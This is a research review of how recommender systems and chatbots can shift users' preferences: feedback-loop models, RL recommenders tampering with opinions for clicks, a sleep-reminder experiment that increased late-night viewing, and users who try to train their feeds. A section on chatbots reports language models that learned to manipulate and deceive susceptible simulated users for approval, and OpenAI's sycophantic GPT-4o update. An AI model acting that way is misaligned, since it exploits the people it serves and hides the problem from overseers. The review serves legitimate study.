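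Perdomo and colleagues' retraining settles if people react mildly enough, but in Kalimeris and colleagues' model even a mild reaction keeps the loop going. Their loop settles only when the system predicts that the user has no leaning in any direction, and the slightest leaning grows from there. Because the model defines what the user wants in terms of what the system currently predicts, it comes close to assuming the runaway loop that Kalimeris and colleagues set out to find.

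Their simulations also suggest how a person might reach rare material. The team made 1% of the items "problematic" and gave the users a slight initial leaning towards the features of those items. The system showed these users more and more problematic items, even when the team cut the share of such items in the catalogue to 0.1%. It first showed them ordinary items with similar features, which acted as a "bridge".

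The team then ran an experiment with Facebook users whose video feeds had averaged more than 25% videos with borderline nudity over a week. For about 37,000 of them, it cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their usual value, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

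Kalimeris and colleagues present this as support for their account, but they measured exposure and behaviour, not taste. The rise in interactions counts slightly against the idea that amplification benefits the platform, because Facebook's ranking had apparently been showing these people more borderline videos than was good for engagement.

### When repetition bores people

In all these models, liking something can lead people to like it more, but people also tire of songs. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, combined the two tendencies in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (Journal of Cultural Economics, 2026). In his model, enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls. He outlines the argument in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*.

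A recommender can go wrong here in two ways. It may model how taste develops but optimize for only the next few months, the period most platform tests cover, when a taste for a new genre can take years to form. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed property of the music. It then plays a good song until the listener is tired of it, and records the drop in engagement as a drop in quality. Its predictions can still become extremely accurate, because it is predicting the boredom that its own choices produce.

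*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes one such trap, which the paper calls "straddling". The system alternates between a good item that it has overplayed and a mediocre one that it shows just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre. It never learns that resting the good item would restore the listener's enjoyment. Knight ran 1,000 trials of the model, and moderate prediction errors left simulated listeners better off because they gave favourites a rest and unfamiliar styles a chance. Larger errors hurt listeners because the recommendations then carried too little information.

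Knight's main illustration is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. He argues that a modern recommender would have tested it on fans of disco and funk, measured low engagement and stopped recommending it. That is plausible, but by his own account black radio was also reluctant to play hip-hop for years, so human gatekeepers made much the same mistake. The model has no data from real listeners, and testing it properly would take an experiment lasting years.

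Knight's recommenders fail because they are too short-sighted to accept low engagement now while building a taste that would increase engagement later. But a system that learned to do this would also have learned to cultivate users' tastes for its own advantage.

### Giving up clicks now for more later

In a simple version of the choice, a recommender has ten showings to divide between two items. People click on item X 50% of the time, however often they see it. They click on item Y 40% of the time at first, but each showing raises that rate by ten percentage points, up to 90%.

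| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% each | 5.0 |
| Y | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% each | 7.5 |

A short-sighted system compares 50% with 40% and picks X every time, while a system that plans for all ten showings picks Y. Planning for four showings is enough, because Y's total equals X's after three and exceeds it after four.

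Reinforcement learning is the standard way to build recommenders that plan ahead. It trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, once for each step into the future. If the factor is 0, only the next click counts, and the system chooses X. A factor of 0.6, which makes each click count for 60% as much as the one before, is already high enough for the system to choose Y.

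A short-sighted system can also change the user by accident. Suppose a system that optimizes only for the next click shows Y twice while exploring. Y's click rate is now 60%, so the system switches to Y and stays with it. It has then changed the user as much as the planner would have.

One way to discourage the planner from changing the user is to subtract a penalty from its click total for each step that moves the user. Choosing Y throughout moves the user ten points in each of five steps and gains 2.5 clicks over choosing X. If the penalty is more than 0.5 clicks per step, Y's net total falls below X's total of 5.0, and the planner chooses X again.

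These numbers don't show whether the change is bad, because Y could be hip-hop or videos that make people angry at their neighbours.

### Learning algorithms that found the incentive

An incentive affects a system's behavior only if the system learns to respond to it during training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "hidden" if a learning algorithm behaves as though it were absent, and uses small tests to see what would reveal it.

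In one test, a program repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by one point. Constant defection therefore averages −0.5 a round, and constant cooperation averages 0. Cooperation represents accepting less reward now to make the future easier, as the recommender does when it shows Y. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect, and a basic version did.

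They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs now cooperated, although the reward had not changed. A copy that has been cooperating is benefiting from its previous move when the copies are compared, so it tends to survive and spread. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also led to cooperation without population-based training. It cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even with a discount factor of 0.

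A company can apply the same kind of selection by hand on a real platform. If it runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the best figures, it may favour a version that changed its users during the month, even if every version was built to predict only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article at the top of the page always increased the reader's interest in its topic. Readers used the service more if they liked the top article and less if they didn't. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Population-based training increased the shift in interests only for recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced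 it for less accurate ones.

A platform that tracks only the average taste of its current readers cannot distinguish a change in taste from a loss of readers. If everyone who dislikes angry news leaves, the average remaining reader likes it more, even if no individual has changed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender built to plan. They drew a causal diagram in which a recommendation can affect the next click directly and can also affect the user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks. A system that gains through the second path has an incentive to influence opinions. They say a system "exploits" user tampering if it has learned to recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences. The definition doesn't require the system to have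 a plan in any human sense, or even to represent what the user thinks.

The simulated system made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%.

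With the two left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and then it switched to left-wing ones. The system used tampering to its advantage with every user except the centrist.

Some invented numbers illustrate how showing right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's click rate for left-wing articles by a tenth of its current value, up to a limit of 75%. Seven of them raise the rate from 40% to that limit. The expected number of clicks is 0.7 from those seven articles and 17.25 from the 23 left-wing articles that follow, or about 18 in all. Showing left-wing articles all 30 times would give an expected 12 clicks.

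The result depends on the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote into the simulation. They based it on studies of polarisation but acknowledge that it is greatly simplified. They also chose a form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best strategy eventually, so that if it failed to find the trick, a weak algorithm would not be the reason. That was a sensible way to test whether the trick can be learned, but the experiment provides much less evidence about whether a large neural network would find it among millions of users and videos, where any single recommendation probably has a tiny, noisy effect on someone's opinions.

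They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but only the probability of clicking changes in the simulation. A real reader who clicked on more left-wing articles after a run of right-wing ones might have become more left-wing, or might just want a break.

### Penalising the change or removing the gain

Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, argue against making recommenders deliberately short-sighted, because the systems would lose useful abilities and could still cause unwanted shifts in users' preferences. They propose estimating how a recommender would change its users and penalising the undesirable changes.

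In a fuller 2022 version of the paper, they trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone used it. They compared the predicted shift with a "safe" one, such as how preferences would have changed without the system's interference, and penalised the difference. In their simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

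One difficulty is that the penalty needed grows with the number of showings. A penalty of just over 0.5 clicks per step works for ten showings. Over 100 showings, Y yields 88.5 clicks against 50 for X, so the penalty would have to exceed 7.7 clicks per step. The user has changed by the same amount, but the system has more showings in which to gain clicks from the change. Applying the penalty at every showing for as long as the user's taste stays away from the baseline would largely fix this.

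The baseline is harder to choose, because nobody observes how a person would have changed without the recommender. Using the person's original taste avoids that problem but penalises every change, including changes the feed didn't cause. Dean and Morgenstern use this baseline and reward a system for keeping people's tastes as they were. Always showing the item closest to a person's taste fails, because their taste gradually drifts all the way to that item. A random mix of items from either side of their taste works much better, because the effects roughly cancel out. Someone midway between two kinds of comedy could get each about half the time.

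The method provably keeps preferences nearly unchanged, but only if the available items are varied enough and people become less impressionable over time. It also requires knowing the person's original taste. The system can infer this only from reactions to recommendations, and in the model each recommendation changes that taste a little.

Another approach is to remove the system's reward for changing users, rather than penalize the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss an idea from Everitt and colleagues, in which the designer models a user's tastes at the start and rewards the system for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In the planning example, each showing of Y would then count as 0.4 clicks, however keen on Y the user had become. Ten showings of Y would count as 4.0 clicks, compared with 5.0 for X, so the system would no longer gain by cultivating a taste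 for Y.

The drawback is that the model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics after talking to friends would keep getting a feed based on their old interests. Updating the model on their clicks would fix that but bring back the incentive, because the clicks also reflect what the system has shown them. To avoid this, designers would have to know which changes in a user's interests the system caused.

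Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves each copy of a program to a different environment at every step, so that another copy collects the benefit of any investment. The swapping nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in most of their small tests but did not work well in the news simulation. A fix that passes a simple test may therefore fail in a setting only slightly closer to a real platform.

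Penalizing a system for any change in its users gives it an incentive to keep them as they are, perhaps by hiding a good argument that might change their minds. A system with no incentive to change users or keep them the same wouldn't gain by hiding the argument, though it may still change users as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues prefer this second approach because they don't want to stop changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

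### Which preferences count

In the planning example, the user prefers X at the start and strongly prefers Y by the end. A penalty measured from the starting point favors the earlier preference and a plain count of clicks favors the later one, but mathematics can't determine which preference is right.

Users' approval after they have changed is weak evidence that the change was good. Someone who has learned to love jazz will usually be glad of it, but successful manipulation could also leave a person glad of the result. Users' reluctance beforehand isn't decisive either, because people who have never enjoyed a kind of music can't fully know what they are turning down, as Knight's hip-hop example illustrates.

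Franklin and colleagues suggest also asking about people's "meta-preferences", meaning what they want to want. A person may enjoy gossip videos but wish they didn't, or dislike opera and wish they could enjoy it. People also have preferences about how their tastes form. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste by taking a course, but object to acquiring the same taste from a feed that had influenced them for months without their noticing. On this view, changes through learning and deliberate effort are acceptable, but changes through manipulation or induced addiction are not.

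A platform can therefore ask users before it tries to change their tastes. A music service could offer to help listeners get into jazz over a few weeks, tell them that some songs might not appeal at first, and let them stop at any time. Listeners who accepted would have chosen to hear the same sequence of songs that the service could have played without asking.

Appealing to meta-preferences won't resolve every case. Philosophers and economists often appeal to what people would want with full information and plenty of time to think. But Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their truest preferences come out in emotional moments, so choosing a calm, well-informed self as the judge already depends on a meta-preference. A faint wish to be a different sort of person also shouldn't automatically override a strong liking. A platform would also have to learn people's meta-preferences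 from surveys or settings, which have the usual problems of stated preferences.

Keeping everyone's preferences fixed would therefore be a poor general goal. It would stop a system from cultivating anger, but also from introducing people to anything they didn't already somewhat like.

### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning, which enables a system to plan. In "Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System" (2019), Chen, Beutel and colleagues describe a YouTube recommender that used reinforcement learning to choose among millions of videos. It learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, which the team reweighted to correct for how those recommenders selected videos. In live tests, it increased the time people spent watching.

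The reward for each recommendation included what the viewer did in the hours that followed, but not later. People usually take longer than that to acquire a taste in music, but Y overtakes X after four showings, and a person can watch four short clips in a couple of minutes. Whether the system could gain by changing someone depends on how quickly tastes respond, which the live tests did not measure.

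A newer system optimizes for longer-term results. "Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System" (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese app Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to shorten the time before people came back to it. Because that time can span days, the system has more opportunity to gain from habits and tastes that form slowly.

Both systems had an incentive to change their users if that was possible, but neither paper shows that the systems did so. Users could watch more or return sooner because the recommendations suited them better, because they had formed a habit, or because their tastes had changed. The companies' usual figures look the same in each case.

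A company could find out more with a test like the one suggested earlier for children's cartoons. One group of users would spend some weeks with a planning recommender and another with a short-sighted one, and then both would choose from the same randomly ordered feed. A difference in their choices might still come from habit, so the company would also have to ask both groups what they valued. It would also have to follow up with the people who had stopped using the app.

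### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots offer more direct evidence of what training on users' reactions can do. In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest, so an average over all users could easily miss the problem. Some safeguards the team tried helped, but others led to subtler manipulation.

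The users were themselves language models, so the experiment can't show how real people would have responded. It still supports part of Kasirzadeh and Evans's argument in a richer setting, because the trained models learned to identify susceptible users and treat them differently, although nobody had directly rewarded them for doing so.

OpenAI had a milder problem with a real product. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained in "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check.

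A model can succeed by flattery without changing anyone's preferences, since most people already like praise. In this it is more like a feed that exploits an existing weakness for angry videos than one that creates the weakness. Constant agreement might still make people more certain of their opinions or less patient with friends who argue, but OpenAI's withdrawal of the update provides no evidence on that. OpenAI did learn that its tests were inadequate. Before the release, some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on a small trial in which people seemed to like the update.

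## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform ran the campaign as a randomised experiment. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that the campaign increased late-night viewing, and that part of the increase lasted for two months. They think the recommender learned about its users from their reactions to the reminders.

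The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and left the ranking unchanged for everyone else. When treated users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small fixed bonus to the score of every reminder video. The platform did not disclose the size of the bonus. A reminder still had to outscore other videos to appear in the feed, and the bonus ended for each user once one had appeared. An average feed has about 400 videos a day, so the bonus directly changed at most one of the roughly 3,200 videos in an average treated user's feed over the eight days.

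### Eight weeks of extra viewing

Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 control users, all active on the first day. The two groups had used the app almost equally in the week before. During the campaign, 18.48% of the treatment group received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group. The treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, the groups did not differ noticeably in exposure or use, which suggests that the bonus worked as designed.

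The extra use shrank after the campaign but did not disappear. The table shows how much the treatment group's use exceeded the control group's. Its first row differs slightly from the figures above because it is based on each person's total for the week instead of daily records.

| Week | Total use | Late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +2.07% | +13.82% |
| 1 | +0.86% | +6.93% |
| 2 | +0.80% | +6.14% |
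| 3 | +0.97% | +6.02% |
| 4 | +0.94% | +4.95% |
| 5 | +0.94% | +4.41% |
| 6 | +0.85% | +4.80% |
| 7 | no clear difference | +4.15% |
| 8 | no clear difference | +3.60% |

The late-night figures are reliable, but the evidence on total use is weaker than the main results suggest, because those results treat eight days of one person's viewing as eight independent observations. The weekly estimates count each person once and put the rise in total use during the campaign week between about 1.2% and 2.9%. Among later weeks, only the estimates for weeks 3 to 5 are statistically significant at the 5% level.

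### The effect on people who saw a reminder

Most of the treatment group never received a reminder, so the averages dilute any effect on those who did. The bonus raised the share of people who received a reminder by 16.22 percentage points. If the whole 2.18% rise in total use came from these additional recipients, their use rose by an average of 2.18/0.1622, or about 13.4% of an average user's. Luo and colleagues estimate 13.51% using essentially the same method with a slightly different baseline. Users spend about 1.8 hours a day on the platform, so the increase is roughly 14 minutes a day.

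The calculation assumes that the treatment changed people's viewing only by putting a reminder in their feed, which is plausible because the bonus did nothing else to the ranking. The assumption may be slightly wrong for the roughly 2% of people who would have received a reminder anyway, since the bonus could have moved their reminder to a different hour.

The percentage is also relative to average use, and people who opened the app late at night at least once that week used it about 18% more than average. If the people reached were typical of that group, their own use rose by about 11%. This is still a very large response to one short video, especially one asking them to stop watching.

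### Forced exploration

A recommender can learn that people have a taste only by showing them something that matches it. *PIE* (2023) gives the example of someone who would enjoy basketball videos but has never been shown one, so the system has no data from which to learn this. Engineers therefore design some recommenders to explore, which means showing people items to find out whether they like them. Luo and colleagues call the sleep campaign "forced exploration" because the platform overrode the ranking for another purpose and gave the system data it would not have collected by itself.

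In their model, each user has an ideal share of celebrity videos. The system has an estimate of that share and fills the feed accordingly. New viewing data moves the estimate part of the way towards the ideal:

new estimate = old estimate + ω × (ideal share − old estimate)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Because changing the feed has drawbacks, the system keeps the old share unless the estimate moves by more than a threshold.

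Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ideal share is 10%, the system's estimate is 2%, and the threshold is one percentage point. If ordinary viewing gives an ω of 0.05, the estimate moves by 0.4 points and the feed doesn't change. If the campaign raises ω to 0.25, the estimate moves by two points, and the system fills 4% of the feed with celebrity videos and keeps that share after the bonus ends.

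The equation has the same form as the earlier one for mere exposure, but here the system's estimate changes while the person's taste stays fixed.

Luo and colleagues use the threshold for convenience and do not claim to have observed one in the platform's system, but it affects the result. If a real system kept its data from ordinary viewing, steps of 0.4 points would add up to more than one point within three rounds, and the system would detect the taste without any campaign. It would keep missing the taste only if it discarded small signals or if ordinary viewing revealed almost nothing about that taste.

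### What changed in the feeds

If the system had discovered that treated users liked celebrities, it should have shown them more celebrity videos later. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.58% higher in the treatment group, at about 2.04% of the feed instead of 2.03%. The share of games rose much more, by 3.89%, and astrology and anime also gained more than celebrities did. The shares of books and cars fell by 2.41% and 1.79%.

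Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of celebrity fans. The relationship across the 38 categories is strong. The system may therefore have learned that the treated users resembled celebrity fans in general, and recommended the other things such fans watch. This explanation is reasonable for a system that matches people with similar histories.

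The timing of the changes is harder to explain. During the campaign week, the share of games was already 3.85% higher and the share of books 2.42% lower. Learning should take time to show up in the feed, but these shifts were at full size almost immediately and stayed there while the extra late-night viewing fell by half. A chance difference between the groups that existed before the campaign would produce much the same pattern. Luo and colleagues checked that the groups matched in demographics and app use, but report no such check for the categories in their feeds. Such an imbalance would weaken the evidence about what the system learned, but it would not explain the rise in late-night use, because late-night use was nearly equal in the two groups beforehand.

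The system may also have already had plenty of data on people's interest in celebrities. The average control user's feed had more than eight celebrity videos a day, and even the fifth of users who had been getting the smallest share of such videos received nearly three. One more would add little to that data, unless people's responses to a celebrity speaking directly to them at 3 a.m. were unusually revealing.

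The differences between users don't help much either. Luo and colleagues divided people into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. They expected the largest change in the middle, where the system had some inconclusive evidence of interest. The celebrity share of the feed rose most in the second- and third-highest groups, by 1.13% and 1.71%. It rose by 0.62% in each of the bottom two groups and showed no real change in the top group. But none of these differences between groups is statistically significant, so the pattern could be noise. The prediction was also flexible, because if the bottom group had changed most, one could have said that the system had the least information about those users.

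### Other reasons to stay up

Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the reminders ended. Novelty can't easily explain this lasting increase, though it could explain a burst of interest while the reminders were new.

People may have followed the celebrities who appeared in the reminders and then watched their other videos. Luo and colleagues have no data on follows, so they can't rule this out. Following could explain why each person the campaign reached got about one extra celebrity video a day in the later weeks. It would not explain the seven or so extra games videos they got each day, if the campaign caused those too.

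The reminders may also have advertised celebrities, or the platform itself. To test whether they advertised celebrities, Luo and colleagues looked at the proportion of recommended videos that people played. It should then have risen mainly in categories related to celebrities, but it rose slightly in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. They conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. But people who had decided to stay up would also skip fewer videos of every kind.

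Luo and colleagues argue against the idea that people grew fonder of the platform as a whole by noting that the campaign did not increase viewing of live streams, which a separate part of the app recommends. This is weak evidence because the weekly estimate for live streams is too imprecise to rule out a rise of up to about 3%, more than the rise in total use.

The most serious alternative explanation is habit. A friendly video might keep someone watching for a few more minutes one night, and staying up late might then become routine. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos, but that argument relies heavily on the feed evidence. The way the effect faded fits habit at least as well as it fits learning by the system. If the system had found a lasting taste, the effect should have lasted too, unless newer data had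 outweighed that finding or the system had also found the taste in the control group.

The reminder may have reduced late-night use among people who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign. Their late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### An existing taste or a new one

The campaign is better evidence that the system learned about existing tastes than that it created new ones, mainly because the intervention was so small. One clip of under 30 seconds is unlikely to give anyone a lasting new interest in celebrities, and even less likely to give them one in games or anime. An existing taste needs no time to develop, so people can act on it as soon as the feed shows them relevant videos. The response was largest in the first week, which fits this explanation.

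The experiment can't show that users' tastes stayed the same. The model assumes they did, and nobody asked the users what they wanted. Eight weeks of slightly different feeds could have created interests that the original clip did not.

The viewers may also have learned about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their preferences from what they have consumed, so the range a provider offers can help or hinder them. Someone who had never thought of themselves as a celebrity fan could discover that they were one at the same time as the recommender detected it, and their behaviour would change even though their underlying taste had not.

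The pattern the system learned may also not reflect people's taste, since many people who scroll at 3 a.m. would rather be asleep.

### What a one-week test would have missed

A test that stopped on 6 May would have shown that use rose during the campaign but missed most of the effect. When the weekly estimates are added up, roughly 70% of the extra viewing, both late at night and in total, came in the eight weeks after the campaign. A platform would normally have little reason to keep measuring for that long after switching off the bonus.

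Platforms rarely run long tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. The experts thought short-run and long-run effects seldom go in opposite directions. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The exceptions often involve the quality of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

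A longer test doesn't measure everything the recommender learns, because the treated and control groups usually share one model. If the model learns something useful about celebrity videos in general from treated users' reactions, the control group's recommendations improve too, and the gap between the groups narrows. The lasting gap in the sleep experiment must therefore come from something particular to the treated users, such as their viewing histories or habits.

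Luo and colleagues conclude that their estimates are lower bounds, which is likely but not guaranteed. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of leakage in a test that promoted recent videos in some countries and not in others. Among the untreated countries, viewing of recent videos was higher in those whose tastes overlapped more with the treated ones. But the paper's theory also shows that sharing data can make a change look better than it is, if the old version supplies the more useful data. This could apply to the sleep campaign, because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and most of the data behind their recommendations came from people outside it.

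In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Google researchers Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that ordinary tests of deliberate exploration often show no gain or even a loss. These tests measure the harm from uncertain recommendations but miss most of the benefit of the data, because both groups of users share a model. On a large short-video platform, the researchers trained one model only on data from users who received exploratory recommendations and another only on data from users who did not, then compared the two under the same ordinary ranking. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its lead kept growing over three months.

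Small tests can also miss effects that appear only once everyone has the new version. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes ranking changes at the games platform Roblox that produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch, though it gives no figures. In a small test, the recommender still learns mostly from people using the old version, and creators have little reason to adapt. Separating the data by version solves only the first problem. It also leaves each model with less data to learn from, which Brennan and colleagues warn can handicap one version more than the other.

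The platform could still have helped explain why the sleep campaign backfired by leaving the campaign week's viewing out of everything the recommender learned from, for a random half of each group. If, among people who received the reminder, the extra viewing had stopped early in the half whose data were left out but continued in the other half, the recommender's learning would have been the cause. If it had lasted equally long in both halves, habit would be the better explanation.

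## Users who try to train their own feeds

Luo and colleagues' explanation of the sleep campaign assumes that people's reactions to a video reveal their tastes. People who know a feed is learning from them may react differently, for example by skipping a video they would enjoy so they don't get more like it.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60 said they took steps to influence their feed. Some watched videos that bored them to the end because they were the kind they wanted in their feed. Nearly 30 said they would watch a wider range of things if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. One would have used it for things they liked but "wouldn't want to clog my feed". The respondents came from a website for paid online tasks and were older than most TikTok users, so the figures are only rough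 estimates for TikTok users as a whole.

### A music player that could not learn

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people try to train their feeds. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and 657 people used it for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told different groups different things about the player. It picked songs at random regardless of what participants did, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

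Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing about the algorithm.

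Participants who were told that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who were told that listening time mattered. Those given no hint fell roughly halfway between. Promising participants recommendations led to 3.6 more likes and dislikes and three more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and it shortened the average listening time by about a fifth. These participants seem to have hurried through the songs to give the system more information, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed.

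The hint about listening time did not change the average time people spent on a song. The team had expected it to widen the spread of listening times, because listeners can signal their preferences by playing favourites for longer and cutting other songs short. The spread did widen, but not by a statistically significant amount after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some people may have pressed "like" simply because the instructions mentioned it. Cen and colleagues reply that the hint about listening time reduced likes and dislikes without mentioning them. Obedience also can't easily explain the effect of promising recommendations, which appeared even among people who got no hint about what to do. But if people used likes to get better recommendations, as the team argues, the hint about likes should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, and it didn't. The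 team suggests that people already thought of likes as the best way to steer a music service.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. During the experiment, one had clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to get more punk. The paper reports that 47% of participants clearly described such behaviour on real platforms. ChatGPT produced that figure by sorting the written answers ten times, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a third or 60% would be nearly as believable. The researchers did not test whether any of these efforts got people better music.

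### Skipping something enjoyable

Skipping a good video can be sensible. Suppose a viewer gets one unit of enjoyment from a cat video and 1.5 units from a documentary. If she watches the cat video, 80% of her later videos will be about cats and 20% will be documentaries. If she skips it, those shares will be reversed. Skipping loses her one unit now but raises her average enjoyment per later video from 1.1 to 1.4 units, so it is the better choice if she plans at least four videos ahead.

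Haupt and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which users choose what to watch partly to tell the platform who they are. Their main example has a larger and a smaller group of users. Both groups like mainstream videos, and each also has a favourite kind that the other group doesn't like at all. The platform first offers each new user an average of about one randomly chosen kind of video. It then guesses the user's group and recommends that group's favourite kind. This second phase matters twice as much to users as the first.

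In one case, the smaller group likes 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of its own kind. Watching the mainstream videos they like would give these users 0.3 units of enjoyment on average in the first phase, but it would also raise by about 19 percentage points the chance that the platform misclassifies them as part of the larger group. A misclassification would lose them 1.8 units, so the expected loss of about 0.35 is greater than the enjoyment. They therefore skip all mainstream videos, while the larger group just watches what it likes.

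Haupt and colleagues add that the smaller group would watch even videos it dislikes, if they are of its own kind, to strengthen the signal. Their example does not support this, because its platform already recommends that kind to anyone who has skipped the other two. But some of their survey respondents did report watching videos they disliked for this purpose.

The wasted enjoyment comes from the platform taking people's choices at face value, not from a conflict of interest, since the platform in this model has the same goals as its users. Members of the smaller group also make things worse for one another, because their choices lead the platform to infer that the group's tastes are narrower than they are. One remedy is for the platform to promise that mainstream videos won't count towards recommendations. The smaller group could then enjoy them freely, but the platform would have less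 information and would identify some of the group's members less reliably.

The users in the model know exactly how the platform will respond, but real users have to guess. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would watch to get fewer make-up videos, and most picked American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices in this part of the survey by what men and women traditionally like. A recommender that learned from such choices could record an interest in football that the person does not have.

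Planning ahead is harder for people who struggle to stop watching. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person whose deliberation determines whether they open an item and whose impulse determines how long they stay. Suppose a tempting video holds them for ten minutes on average and a useful one for four. A system that maximises viewing time will keep offering the tempting kind unless the person opens it less than 40% of the time, even if they always open the useful kind. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, which is worthwhile only to people who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that they may need to look a long way ahead, but that a signal requiring a little extra effort, such as an additional click to register strong disinterest, can greatly reduce how far. This is a good argument for feedback buttons, provided that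 the system responds to them.

### Cutting back to protect an opinion

Some people may worry less about what the feed will show them than about what it will do to them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who ration their viewing to limit how far their opinions drift. Opinions run from −1, firmly against something, to 1, firmly in favour. Watching an item changes an opinion by this rule:

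new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × item

The simulations use α = 0.25 and β = 0.2. Someone who starts at −1 and watches an endless series of items at 1 ends up at about 0.38, mildly in favour of what they used to oppose. Each skipped item moves their opinion five ninths of the way back to the original. Three skips in a row would take this person from 0.38 to −0.88.

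The paper compares three viewing policies. The opinion of a person who always watches drifts furthest. A person who halves their viewing in each period eventually stops watching and returns to their original opinion, but gets no further enjoyment from the platform. The third policy, cutting back only when one's opinion has moved by more than a set tolerance, did best in simulations that gave equal weight to enjoyment and to keeping one's opinion.

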